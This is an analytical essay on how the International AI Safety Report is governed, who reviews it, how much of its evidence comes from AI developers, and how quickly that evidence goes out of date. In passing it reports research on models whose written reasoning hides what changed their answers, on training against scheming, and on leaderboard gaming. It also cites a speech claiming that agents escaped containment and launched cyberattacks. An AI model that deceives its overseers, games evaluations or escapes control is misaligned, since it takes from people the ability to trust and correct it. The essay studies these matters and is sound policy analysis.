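The secretariat matters more. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, it advises the Chair on whom to recruit as writers and coordinates the edits that follow the panel's comments. It has no vote on the wording, but because it turns some thirty sets of comments into a list of edits, it can easily affect which comments get attention. The institute also has a stake in the contents, because it tests models itself and the writers use its results. In the interim edition, Bengio thanked five organisations for feedback, all of them British and one of them the institute.

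In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. A year later the Report, whose secretariat sits in that institute, also dropped bias from its scope, which looks suspicious. Bengio says he narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", and he had other reasons to narrow it. No public evidence suggests that British officials asked for the cut, but public sources can't rule it out because the team hasn't published a record of the consultation.

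There is also evidence against British control of the report. Bengio wrote in his 2024 and 2025 forewords that the UK government had agreed to "complete independence" for the writers. About a hundred experts worked on each full edition, many of them outspoken academics with secure jobs, and none appears to have complained publicly of British interference. The UK government also described its role as temporary in January 2025, when it agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they found a long-term international home. They had not found one when the 2026 edition came out.

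### Officials and academics on the panel

The other governments have only their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, who give "technical feedback only". Some are civil servants who can speak for a ministry's needs, and others are professors with no mandate to do so. The table sorts the 29 countries of the 2026 edition using their nominees' job titles in the July 2025 list of Bengio's panel. It leaves out the United States and adds Australia's Liming Zhu, who filled a vacant seat. A few other nominees may have changed by February.

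| Where the nominee works | Countries | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry, state agency or minister's office | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom | 14 |
| University or research institute | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain | 8 |
| Advisory or policy body close to government | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine | 4 |
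| Company | Japan, Mexico | 2 |
| Seat vacant in July 2025 | Philippines | 1 |

Some of these are judgement calls. Germany's nominee, for example, runs a research centre with both public and private backers. The list also describes South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, as an adviser to a communications minister, the same job it gives for Nigeria's nominee. This must be a copying error, because Lee is a professor at Seoul National University. The nominees of the EU, the OECD and the UN are all officials, which brings the total to 17 officials out of 32. About half the panel are therefore government or intergovernmental staff rather than independent scientists.

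Ireland provides the best public example of what a smaller state's nominee can achieve. Its nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the state research funder, wrote both entries on the interim edition's page of differing views. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers feeling the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education and democratic processes, cover a range of regulatory approaches, and discuss human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission.

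He may have had some success on tone. The introductory page of the January 2025 edition includes a statement, absent from the same page of the interim edition, that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications". He seems to have lost on human rights, which the 2026 edition mentions among the broader concerns it leaves to other assessments, such as the UN panel's. An Irish official can therefore get an objection printed under their country's name, which is more than most reviewers can do, but cannot make the writers act on it.

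### The American withdrawal

The United States, which has far more leverage than Ireland, had left by February 2026 and no longer had a nominee. Its nominee in July 2025 was Abby Warren, a Department of Commerce lawyer who had replaced Saif Khan of the same department. Bengio confirmed at the time of the departure that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one, adding that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether American officials objected to the contents or just wanted no part in an international project.

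The second explanation fits what the administration was doing elsewhere. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That September the United States used a UN Security Council debate to oppose "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Axios (2025) reported that no American officials spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event alongside the General Assembly that month, although policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India did. A government with this record could well have refused to sign any text.

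The US withdrawal gives smaller states some reassurance that the Report is independent. The United States has more frontier developers in its jurisdiction than any other country, and the Report still came out without its backing, in time for the summit in India. Any concessions the writers made to keep US support did not secure it.

Without a US nominee, the panel has lost its formal link to the Department of Commerce's centre for testing AI models, one of the few public bodies that see frontier models before release. A regulator in Brasília or Nairobi who quotes the Report to an American company can also no longer say that the US government had a nominee on the panel.

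### Companies as reviewers

Companies did not review the interim edition. Bengio explained in a closing note that he had excluded them "to avoid conflicts of interest". He also invited them to submit evidence for the next edition, because they were driving the advances in AI and doing much of the research on risk that the report cites.

Fourteen companies then reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Those four also reviewed the 2026 edition, as did OpenAI, the most notable company missing from the 2025 list. The Chinese developer Zhipu was on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one, and no other large Chinese developer replaced it. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek appears on either list. The eighteen companies on the 2026 list are otherwise more varied, and include Naver and LG from South Korea, Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya.

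The Report separates its authors from companies more strictly than the UN does. Nobody on its 2026 writing team lists a frontier developer as their employer, while the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft among the people responsible for the UN panel's assessment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that the UN panel have separate advisory councils for companies and civil society, and one of its recommendations would allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

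The line between industry and the other contributors is less clear in some cases. Japan's nominee on the Report's advisory panel is the chief technology officer of Sony. The 2026 edition lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, under civil society. It also acknowledges dozens of "informal reviewers" by name but does not give their employers. One is James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

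Outsiders can't see what these reviewers asked for, because the editions print neither the review comments nor the writers' answers, and the 2024 rules don't provide for publishing the comments. AI Forum New Zealand, an association that reviewed the 2025 edition, describes the work as confidential in its notice *Shaping Global AI Safety* and says that 80 organisations worldwide were invited. The 2025 edition credits 33. If the figure of 80 is right, most of those invited either declined or didn't reply, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI was one of them.

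Confidential review helps because a company may correct a mistake about its own model more frankly in private. But company staff know things about their models that no academic knows, so the writers may be unable to judge whether a proposed correction is accurate or only suits the company. If the comments were public, a rival company or a former employee could challenge a misleading one.

The published text gives some indirect evidence that AI companies do not control the report. Five frontier developers read the 2026 draft, yet the published version still says that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves and that the pace of development can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk. Companies that controlled the text would presumably have removed those statements. They may still have obtained small technical changes, such as a softer verb in a sentence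 about a safeguard, which readers could not detect from the final version.

### The Chair's other roles

Bengio has the final say, so every reviewer, whether from a ministry or a company, is trying to persuade him. He also leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. He founded Mila, which supplies about a third of the secretariat. He argues in public for action on AI risk. When the UN panel released its preliminary report, Xinhua quoted him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

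Even an honest Chair who thinks the danger is grave may choose writers who agree with him, devote more pages to loss of control than to biased welfare algorithms, and read ambiguous evidence as alarming. LawZero also has an easier time raising money if governments believe that existing approaches to AI are unsafe. And a small ministry might see that the Report agrees with the UN panel's assessment and conclude that two independent bodies have reached the same view, even though the same man chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel.

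Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation did not cover the Report. But the Report's own rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, and its contributor lists give affiliations but not funding or shareholdings. A reader who wanted to check the Report's writers for similar ties would have to research them independently.

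The Report is on the whole more cautious than Bengio's own statements, which suggests that his personal views don't dominate it. The 2026 edition states that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, though they are improving in relevant areas. When Bengio wanted to add his own views to the January 2025 edition, he put them in a signed note, clearly separate from the shared text. OpenAI had announced strong test results for a model called o3 after the writers had finished, and Bengio explained what he thought the results meant for the risks. He included himself among the experts who had thought one of them was out of reach.

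Two other safeguards are the sceptics on the team and the ban on policy recommendations, which keeps Bengio's own proposals out. Still, the range of opinion has limits. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio. Hinton, who shares Bengio's worries, is a senior adviser, but LeCun, who has called worries about an existential threat from AI "complete B.S.", is not.

The weakest safeguard is the recording of dissent. The rules give only members of the Expert Advisory Panel, not the writers or senior advisers, a right to have their differing views noted. The UK government's notice about Bengio's panel still described that option in July 2025. In January 2025 the contributors jointly stated that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 introduction says only that contributors "differ on some points". Neither edition identifies who disagreed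 about what, and neither contents page lists a section of differing views like the one Seoighe used.

This is a loss for smaller states in particular. Casper and Kapoor, for example, disagree about acting on speculative estimates of risk. An official deciding how much to spend on an unlikely catastrophe would learn more from a page explaining their reasons than from a sentence they could both accept.

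### What the climate panel does differently

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, handles both governments and dissent differently. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has worked on all three editions of the Report, describes the IPCC's methods in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He calls the Report the best synthesis of evidence available but argues that nobody has a proper process for forming a scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the large AI conference, to take on that job rather than the Report's team, which already has a heavy workload.

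At the IPCC, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses the authors from the nominees, considering expertise, region, gender and discipline. No single person has Bengio's power over who writes. The authors reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote, and use a fixed vocabulary in which a word such as "likely" stands for a stated range of probability. Bommasani adds that the reports include dissenting comments from authors and reviewers. The IPCC also publishes the review comments on its drafts with the authors' replies, so anyone can see what an oil-exporting government asked for and how the authors responded.

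The IPCC's member governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and all those present must agree to each line. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. The IPCC has 195 member governments, so Rwanda and Chile have a say in every sentence, as do many countries with no nominee on the Report's panel. Once a government has accepted a sentence, it can't easily dispute the science in later negotiations. The Report cannot give governments this kind of ownership of the text, although people often write as if it did. The PR Newswire announcement calls the 2026 edition "backed by" its panel, and even Bommasani credits the 2025 edition with "the endorsement of 30 nations", though those nations had only nominated people to comment on it.

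Line-by-line approval is slow and makes reports somewhat less candid. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, while Bengio's team published three editions and two Key Updates in the two years and three months after the Bletchley summit. Governments also use the approval process to protect themselves. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on mitigation, although the figures remained in the longer chapters.

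The governments most likely to object to wording in an AI report would be those with frontier developers at home. Under the IPCC's rule, the United States could have stayed on the panel and blocked any sentence it disliked about American companies, whereas the Report's rules allowed it only to comment or leave. A smaller state that wants frank information about frontier developers is probably better off without a vote on the wording, because the United States and China would get the same vote.

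The IPCC's other practices would have much smaller drawbacks. Bengio's team could publish the review comments and its replies some months after each edition, let writers as well as panel members record dissent, and ask contributors to declare their funding. None of this would give any government a veto or delay the text. It would take staff time, and some companies might comment less freely, but an official in a country with no seat on the panel could then see what the companies had asked for and whether they got it.

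## How much of the evidence comes from developers

Eighteen companies commented on the draft of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but companies may matter more to the Report as sources of evidence. The Report marks which of its 1,451 references come from the AI industry, so readers can count them.

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it, or if more than half of its authors work for such a company. The asterisk appears in the reference list and in the bracketed citations in the text. For example, the statement that AI systems can produce photorealistic images, short videos and music has six references, all with asterisks.

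### Counting the asterisks

The Report numbers its references in order of first citation, so each section has an unbroken run of new numbers. Readers can repeat the count by finding where a section's run starts and ends and counting the asterisks within it. The table covers references 1 to 858, which span chapter 1 (what AI can do) and nearly all of chapter 2 (the risks). It stops partway through the section on human autonomy and leaves out chapter 3, on risk management. The text shows where each run begins and ends in chapter 1, but the boundaries in chapter 2 are inferred from the subjects of the references, so a section's total there may be off by one or two.

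| Part of the 2026 edition | New references | With an asterisk | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of example AI systems | 39 | 31 | 79% |
| Rest of "What is general-purpose AI?" | 72 | 14 | 19% |
| Current capabilities | 81 | 27 | 33% |
| Capabilities by 2030 | 89 | 20 | 22% |
| AI-generated content and crime | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation | 106 | 15 | 14% |
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 28 | 33% |
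| Biological and chemical risks | 74 | 13 | 18% |
| Reliability | 89 | 13 | 15% |
| Loss of control | 63 | 5 | 8% |
| Labour markets | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Human autonomy (to reference 858) | 55 | 2 | 4% |
| Total | 858 | 175 | 20% |

The 20% at the bottom is a poor measure of how far the Report depends on developers. Part of it comes from the list of example systems, where the Report cites company documents mainly to identify products, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3, whose existence needs no independent proof. Without that list, the share falls to 18%.

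A count also gives every reference the same weight. The section on loss of control has few asterisks partly because it cites a lecture by Alan Turing, a 1966 essay on "ultraintelligent" machines and a good deal of recent philosophy. These sources are independent of today's developers but contain no measurements of today's models. The labour section has few asterisks because economists can study jobs with employment records and surveys. A low share of asterisks can therefore mean that the evidence is independent, or that there isn't much evidence.

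This method counts each source only where it first appears, so it leaves repeated sources out of the counts for later sections. In the section on current capabilities, adding the seven sources first cited earlier raises the count from 27 of 81 to 32 of 88. The biology section is probably affected more. The system cards for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are likely sources for that section's best-known claim, but they aren't among its 13 because they first appear in the list of example systems.

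"AI company" is also a broad category. It includes the consultancy McKinsey, and six of the 28 marked references on cyberattacks come from security companies such as CrowdStrike and Check Point. These security companies don't build frontier models, and they have their own reason to make attacks sound common, since they sell protection against them. The cyber and biology sections depend about equally on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although the table makes the cyber section look almost twice as dependent on industry. Those three developers or their staff published or mostly wrote 14 of the 86 references on cyberattacks (16%) and 13 of the 74 on biology (18%), counting two Google DeepMind biology papers that lack an asterisk.

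Some asterisks are missing or misplaced. The Chinese company DeepSeek's own report on its R1 model has an asterisk, but its later paper on the model in *Nature* doesn't. Asterisks are also missing from Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind most current models, and from Google DeepMind's papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. One OpenAI paper and one Anthropic paper are unmarked even though the reference list names the company as the publisher. A British survey about deepfakes has an asterisk although its four authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute, a public research body.

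At least ten of the Report's 858 references seem to meet its own rule for an asterisk but don't have one. Marking them would raise the developers' share of all references by only a percentage point or two. It would matter more in the section on loss of control, where marking three Anthropic papers would raise the number of references with an asterisk from five to eight.

Readers who skip the marked sources may also depend on very few others. In the section on capabilities by 2030, the research group Epoch AI published or led about 20 of the 89 references, as many as all the companies together. Epoch AI is independent, but some of its figures are estimates of things developers don't disclose, such as the computing power behind a model, and those estimates can be wrong.

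### Safeguards against novice weapon makers

The opening pages of the 2026 edition have no references, so an official tracing a claim made there has to find it in the relevant section and then check the reference list. Three prominent claims lead to quite different kinds of source.

One of the report's findings is that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Four documents in the reference list, all marked with asterisks, are probably its sources: the system cards for ChatGPT Agent and Claude Opus 4, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Anthropic's account of why it activated stricter protections.

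The developers were responsible for these tests and needed nobody's permission to run them. Outsiders could take part only if a company invited them. Anyone with an account can later check part of the claim by seeing whether the released model refuses dangerous requests. But the developers wanted to know what the model could do without those refusals, and ordinary customers can't get a version that lacks them. A university in Nairobi that put the same questions to the public product would mostly be testing its safeguards.

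The claim is also weaker than it may sound, since "could not rule out" doesn't mean that a model helped anybody. It could be true of a dangerous model, or of a fairly harmless one that the company hadn't tested well enough to be sure. A government should worry more when a company concludes that it *can* rule out serious help and releases a model without the extra safeguards, because that conclusion saves the company money and trouble, and outsiders are no better able to check it.

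The Report cites some independent evidence on related questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, and a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, of whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. Neither has an asterisk. RAND found no significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot, but it used models from 2023. The virology questions can show that a newer model gives the right answer, but not that a beginner could carry it out in a laboratory. To test that, researchers need what the Report calls an uplift study, which compares people with and without a model's help. The developer would have to supply a version without safeguards for the study to measure the model's full abilities.

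### Programming tasks that take half an hour

The claim by Bengio and colleagues that agents can now "reliably" finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour rests on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper without an asterisk by the independent evaluator METR. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. The half-hour figure is for an 80% success rate.

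"Reliably" therefore allows one failure in five. Bengio and colleagues write later in the same edition that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings, and that the test tasks are tidier than real work. A ministry that read only the opening pages would miss both qualifications. An asterisk couldn't have alerted anyone to them, because neither has anything to do with developers.

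METR designed and ran the tests, but its dependence on developers varies by model. It needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release, but it can use a released model on much the same terms as any other customer. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so METR needs no continuing access from the developer to test one. The reference list includes a METR evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek-V3.

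Another laboratory could check the half-hour figure for released models if it had the tasks and enough money to run the agents. Timing its own programmers as well would cost more. A developer can't easily prevent such a check while the model is on sale, but if it withdraws an old model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

The asterisks are slightly confusing here because a reader could easily mistake the whole finding for a company's claim. The section on capabilities by 2030 cites METR's study for this finding, along with an OpenAI paper from 2021, which is marked with an asterisk. The OpenAI paper can't show what agents could do in 2025, so it presumably supports the comparison with older models in the same sentence.

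### 77% of the vulnerabilities

Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". The competition is almost certainly the AI Cyber Challenge, because the section on cyberattacks cites its results and the percentage is the same. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help.

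The published results don't support the sentence in the summary. According to DARPA, the organisers planted 70 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code, and the teams found 54 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists this 77% under aggregate results, meaning that it combines the findings of all seven finalists. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that its system found 28 vulnerabilities. Even if all 28 were planted, that would be 40% of the 70.

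The organisers had planted the flaws in real software, and seven systems together found about three quarters of them. That is impressive, especially as the semifinalists had found only 37% a year earlier, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). DARPA reports that the teams also found 18 genuine flaws, but these can't be turned into a percentage because nobody knows how many more the software contains. A minister who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that a single AI program can find three quarters of the weaknesses in the national tax system.

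No frontier developer ran this test. According to DARPA (2024), the organisers used a public scoring algorithm at the semifinal stage and verified the results themselves. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* identifies the winners as a team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. The third-placed team, Theori, had members in the United States and South Korea. People from South Korea, a country without a frontier developer, therefore had a large part in the result.

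Developers did help with access to the large language models that the systems used. The Record reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each provided technical support and $350,000 in credits for using their models. The competition depended much more on the companies keeping their models available than on these gifts, because DARPA had announced $29.5 million in prizes and could probably have paid for the models itself. In the final round, the systems used only about $82,000 worth of language models, out of $359,000 in total computing costs.

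It is also the easiest of the three claims to check. Teams had to agree to release their systems in order to compete in the final and accept prizes, and The Record reports that DARPA released four of the seven immediately and promised the other three within weeks. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the competition, uses the systems' source code and records of their runs to examine why some did better than others. A national cyber agency with a few good engineers could download one of the systems and try it on its own software, though it would have to pay for a language model.

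The mistake is in the claim with the best public record. It remained after a review by about thirty government and international nominees and eighteen companies, and neither of the two sources cited on the competition has an asterisk that might make a reader suspicious. But DARPA's results are public, so anyone can find the mistake in a few minutes. If the report had made a similar mistake about an unpublished biological test, an official in a smaller state would have had little chance of noticing.

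### Independent work that needs a developer

The asterisk shows who wrote or published a source, but not who funded the work or whose permission the researchers needed. Both can matter as much as the authors' employers.

Two studies of how chatbots affect people's emotional lives have the same eleven authors, four from OpenAI and seven from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neither study has an asterisk, because fewer than half are from OpenAI. Yet one of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-Being on ChatGPT* (2025), analysed how people really use ChatGPT, with data that only OpenAI could provide. It would have had an asterisk if two of the MIT authors had worked for OpenAI instead, but it would have depended on the company just as much even if none of the eleven had worked there.

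The section on loss of control has a similar case. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which examines whether a particular kind of training makes OpenAI's models less likely to pursue hidden aims. OpenAI had to be involved because it controls the models and their training. The paper is unmarked. Such cooperation can produce better evidence than outsiders could get alone, but it happens only when a developer wants it to.

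Company funding is harder to spot. The biology section cites two documents from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Neither has an asterisk, because the Forum is a non-profit. One of them is about the Forum's grants for research on biological risks from AI. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems, but the Report's reference to FrontierMath has no asterisk either. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry funded about a tenth of papers at leading AI conferences, and the Report's reference list would not distinguish those papers from the rest.

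Even researchers who use a model as ordinary customers need a kind of permission to test its safety. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which the Report cites and which Bommasani and Kapoor co-wrote with colleagues, argues that companies' terms of use discourage honest safety testing because a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may lose their account. It asks companies to promise not to punish such work.

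The evidence therefore depends on developers to varying degrees, which the Report's single mark can't show. The table sorts the examples by how much a developer controls.

| How researchers get the evidence | What the developer controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public records, or models anyone can download | At most, the original decision to release | Employment data; METR's test of DeepSeek-V3 |
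| Buying ordinary access | Price, terms of use and when to withdraw the model | METR's tests of released models |
| Donated credits or funding | How much work the researchers can afford | DARPA's competition; FrontierMath |
| Special access by agreement | Which models and data the researchers see | The OpenAI and MIT study; Apollo's work with OpenAI |
| The company's own tests or logs | Nearly everything, including what to publish | The 2025 biological safeguards |

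The most dangerous abilities tend to be near the bottom of this table. Researchers can study job losses or the spread of deepfakes with little help from developers, but testing whether an unrestricted model could help a terrorist usually requires the developer's cooperation. The evidence on cyber security falls at both ends of the table. DARPA's competition was open, and government agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States publish their own assessments of the threat. But when criminals use a company's chatbot to plan an attack, often only the company can read the conversation.

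### Companies that report their own failures

The asterisks can also make the Report look more dependent on developers' positive views of their own work than it is. Of the 27 asterisked sources first cited in the section on current capabilities, 14 are in the passages on what AI systems do badly and why tests are unreliable. Discounting every asterisked source would remove some of the Report's best evidence against the industry's claims.

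OpenAI researchers, for instance, co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), about models that confidently state falsehoods. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out a hint that changed its answer, which is awkward for any company that hopes to supervise its models by reading their reasoning. Another marked paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), accused large developers of privately testing many versions of a model on a popular ranking site and publishing only the best scores. Most of its authors worked for the Canadian company Cohere, but Kapoor, one of the Report's prominent sceptics, was also a co-author.

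A finding that embarrasses the company behind it is usually more believable than one that flatters it, but a company may still benefit from publishing unflattering findings. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, and a developer that publishes a paper about a dangerous model may gain a reputation for candour, or for building powerful products, as Salvaggio suspects. The company also chooses which failures to publish, so a paper that is good evidence of one problem may reveal little about how many others the company has found.

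The bracketed citations are more useful than a total count of developer sources because they show whether a claim has other support. For the claim that models invent facts, Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI paper and two academic surveys without asterisks, so the claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's paper. For the finding that coding assistants make developers 20–30% faster on certain tasks, two of the three sources have asterisks, and the third is a study of public-sector programmers by Singapore's government technology agency. Every source for the claim about images, videos and music has an asterisk, but anyone can check that claim in a minute by typing a request. Officials should be most careful where every source has an asterisk and nobody outside the company could repeat the test, as with the biological safeguards.

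## How old the evidence is when governments read it

The report's reference list uses an asterisk to mark who published a source, but the report has no comparable mark for the age of the evidence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report draws on evidence "published before December 2025" and came out on 3 February 2026. An official who opens it in December 2026 is reading about AI as it stood at least a year earlier. A sentence about what AI agents "can now" do refers to some time in 2025, which is easy to forget.

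### Where the time goes

Evidence ages in four stages. Whoever has a result must first publish it, which may take days for a competition score and much longer for a study with human participants. More time passes between publication and the Report's cut-off date. The team then finishes the edition and issues it. Governments use that edition until the next one appears.

The 2026 edition came out about nine weeks after the cut-off, which is quick for a document with 1,451 references and more than a hundred contributors. The time between a paper's publication and the cut-off varied much more. When the edition came out, a paper from late November 2025 was about ten weeks old and one from February 2025 was a year old. Some of the evidence was older, such as the estimate that AI algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year, which comes from a 2024 study.

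The longest stage is the last one, when the published edition is in use. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, the current one will by then be 14 months past its cut-off. The average over its year of use would be about eight months. If the team finished editing in three weeks instead of nine, that average would fall only to just under seven months. Publishing a new edition every six months, with the same nine weeks of editing, would lower it to about five.

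In July 2025, for example, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, under competition-like conditions. That was enough for a gold medal.

| Date | Event | Time since the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | The models reach gold-medal scores | – |
| 15 October 2025 | The first Key Update covers the scores | About 3 months |
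| 30 November 2025 | Last day for new evidence in the 2026 edition | Over 4 months |
| 3 February 2026 | The 2026 edition lists the scores among its key developments | Over 6 months |
| December 2026 | The 2026 edition is still the latest | Over 16 months |

The companies announced their scores in July, so officials who followed the news did not need to wait for the Report to learn them. The first Key Update added context. It explained that such contests use narrower problems than real mathematical work, where people often have incomplete information and several valid approaches. It also cited a study in which the performance of reasoning models fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the test questions. Those qualifications probably justified a three-month wait, but they were less useful after sixteen months, because by then a medal in a school contest had become a poor guide to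 what the best systems could do in mathematics.

### What has changed since the cut-off

The best-known measure of AI agents comes from METR, an independent evaluator. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox, a core writer of the Report's 2026 edition, calls METR's chart of the results "a key reference" for the Report. The chart tracks agents' time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. The 2026 edition gives METR's horizon for programming tasks as about half an hour at 80% success and just over two hours at 50%.

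The two-hour figure was out of date before the edition came out. On 3 January 2026, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used a newer METR result as its example, 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought that forecast was much too low. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR has few tasks that long and the plausible range was therefore wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

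For 80% success, the newest estimate is 26.7 hours for September 2026, from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a critique of such charts. The estimate comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's time horizons. Bengio and colleagues had written that if the horizon kept doubling every seven months, AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Starting from half an hour at the cut-off, that trend gives a little over an hour by September 2026. It fell short partly because it averages over six years. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024.

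Scores on paid work have also risen. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still described AI as failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, so most of the improvement came within about seven months.

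The newest public result on cyberattacks is in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, dated 1 December 2026. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

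The table compares these results with the 2026 edition, or with the best result available just before its cut-off. The last row comes from *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, which the Report's Chair gave on 23 September 2026.

| Subject | At the cut-off | Later evidence | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding tasks, 80% success | About half an hour | 26.7 hours (converted estimate, September 2026) | Naam |
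| Coding tasks, 50% success | Just over two hours | About 12 hours (early 2026) | Cotra |
| Real freelance projects | 2.5% as good as a professional's | 41.3% (November 2026) | Anthropic |
| Cyberattacks | AI can find software flaws and write malicious code | Two models took over the hardest test network in every completed run (December 2026) | UK AI Security Institute |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities for it | Agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks (September 2026) | Bengio |

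As models improve, claims about what AI can do become understatements, and claims about what it cannot do may become false. The 2026 edition's sentence about agents finishing half-hour coding tasks is still true, but an official who relies on it will plan for much weaker systems than the ones on sale. Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently. If the estimate of 26.7 hours is right, AI can now complete some programming tasks that would take a person more than three working days.

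That estimate may be a bad guide to ordinary work. Naam compares the 26.7 hours with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for 80% success (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). By that standard, even the half hour in the 2026 edition was too high. METR uses tidy tasks that a computer can often mark, while the companies' staff bring vague and messy ones. A ministry that wants AI to maintain a tax system should probably give more weight to the companies' figures, but one that worries about attackers should give more weight to the long horizons, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

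The time horizons are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The increase Bengio and colleagues highlighted, from under 10 minutes to half an hour, probably meant less than it seemed because it fell within the range where length made little difference. The increases since then are above 30 minutes and probably mean more.

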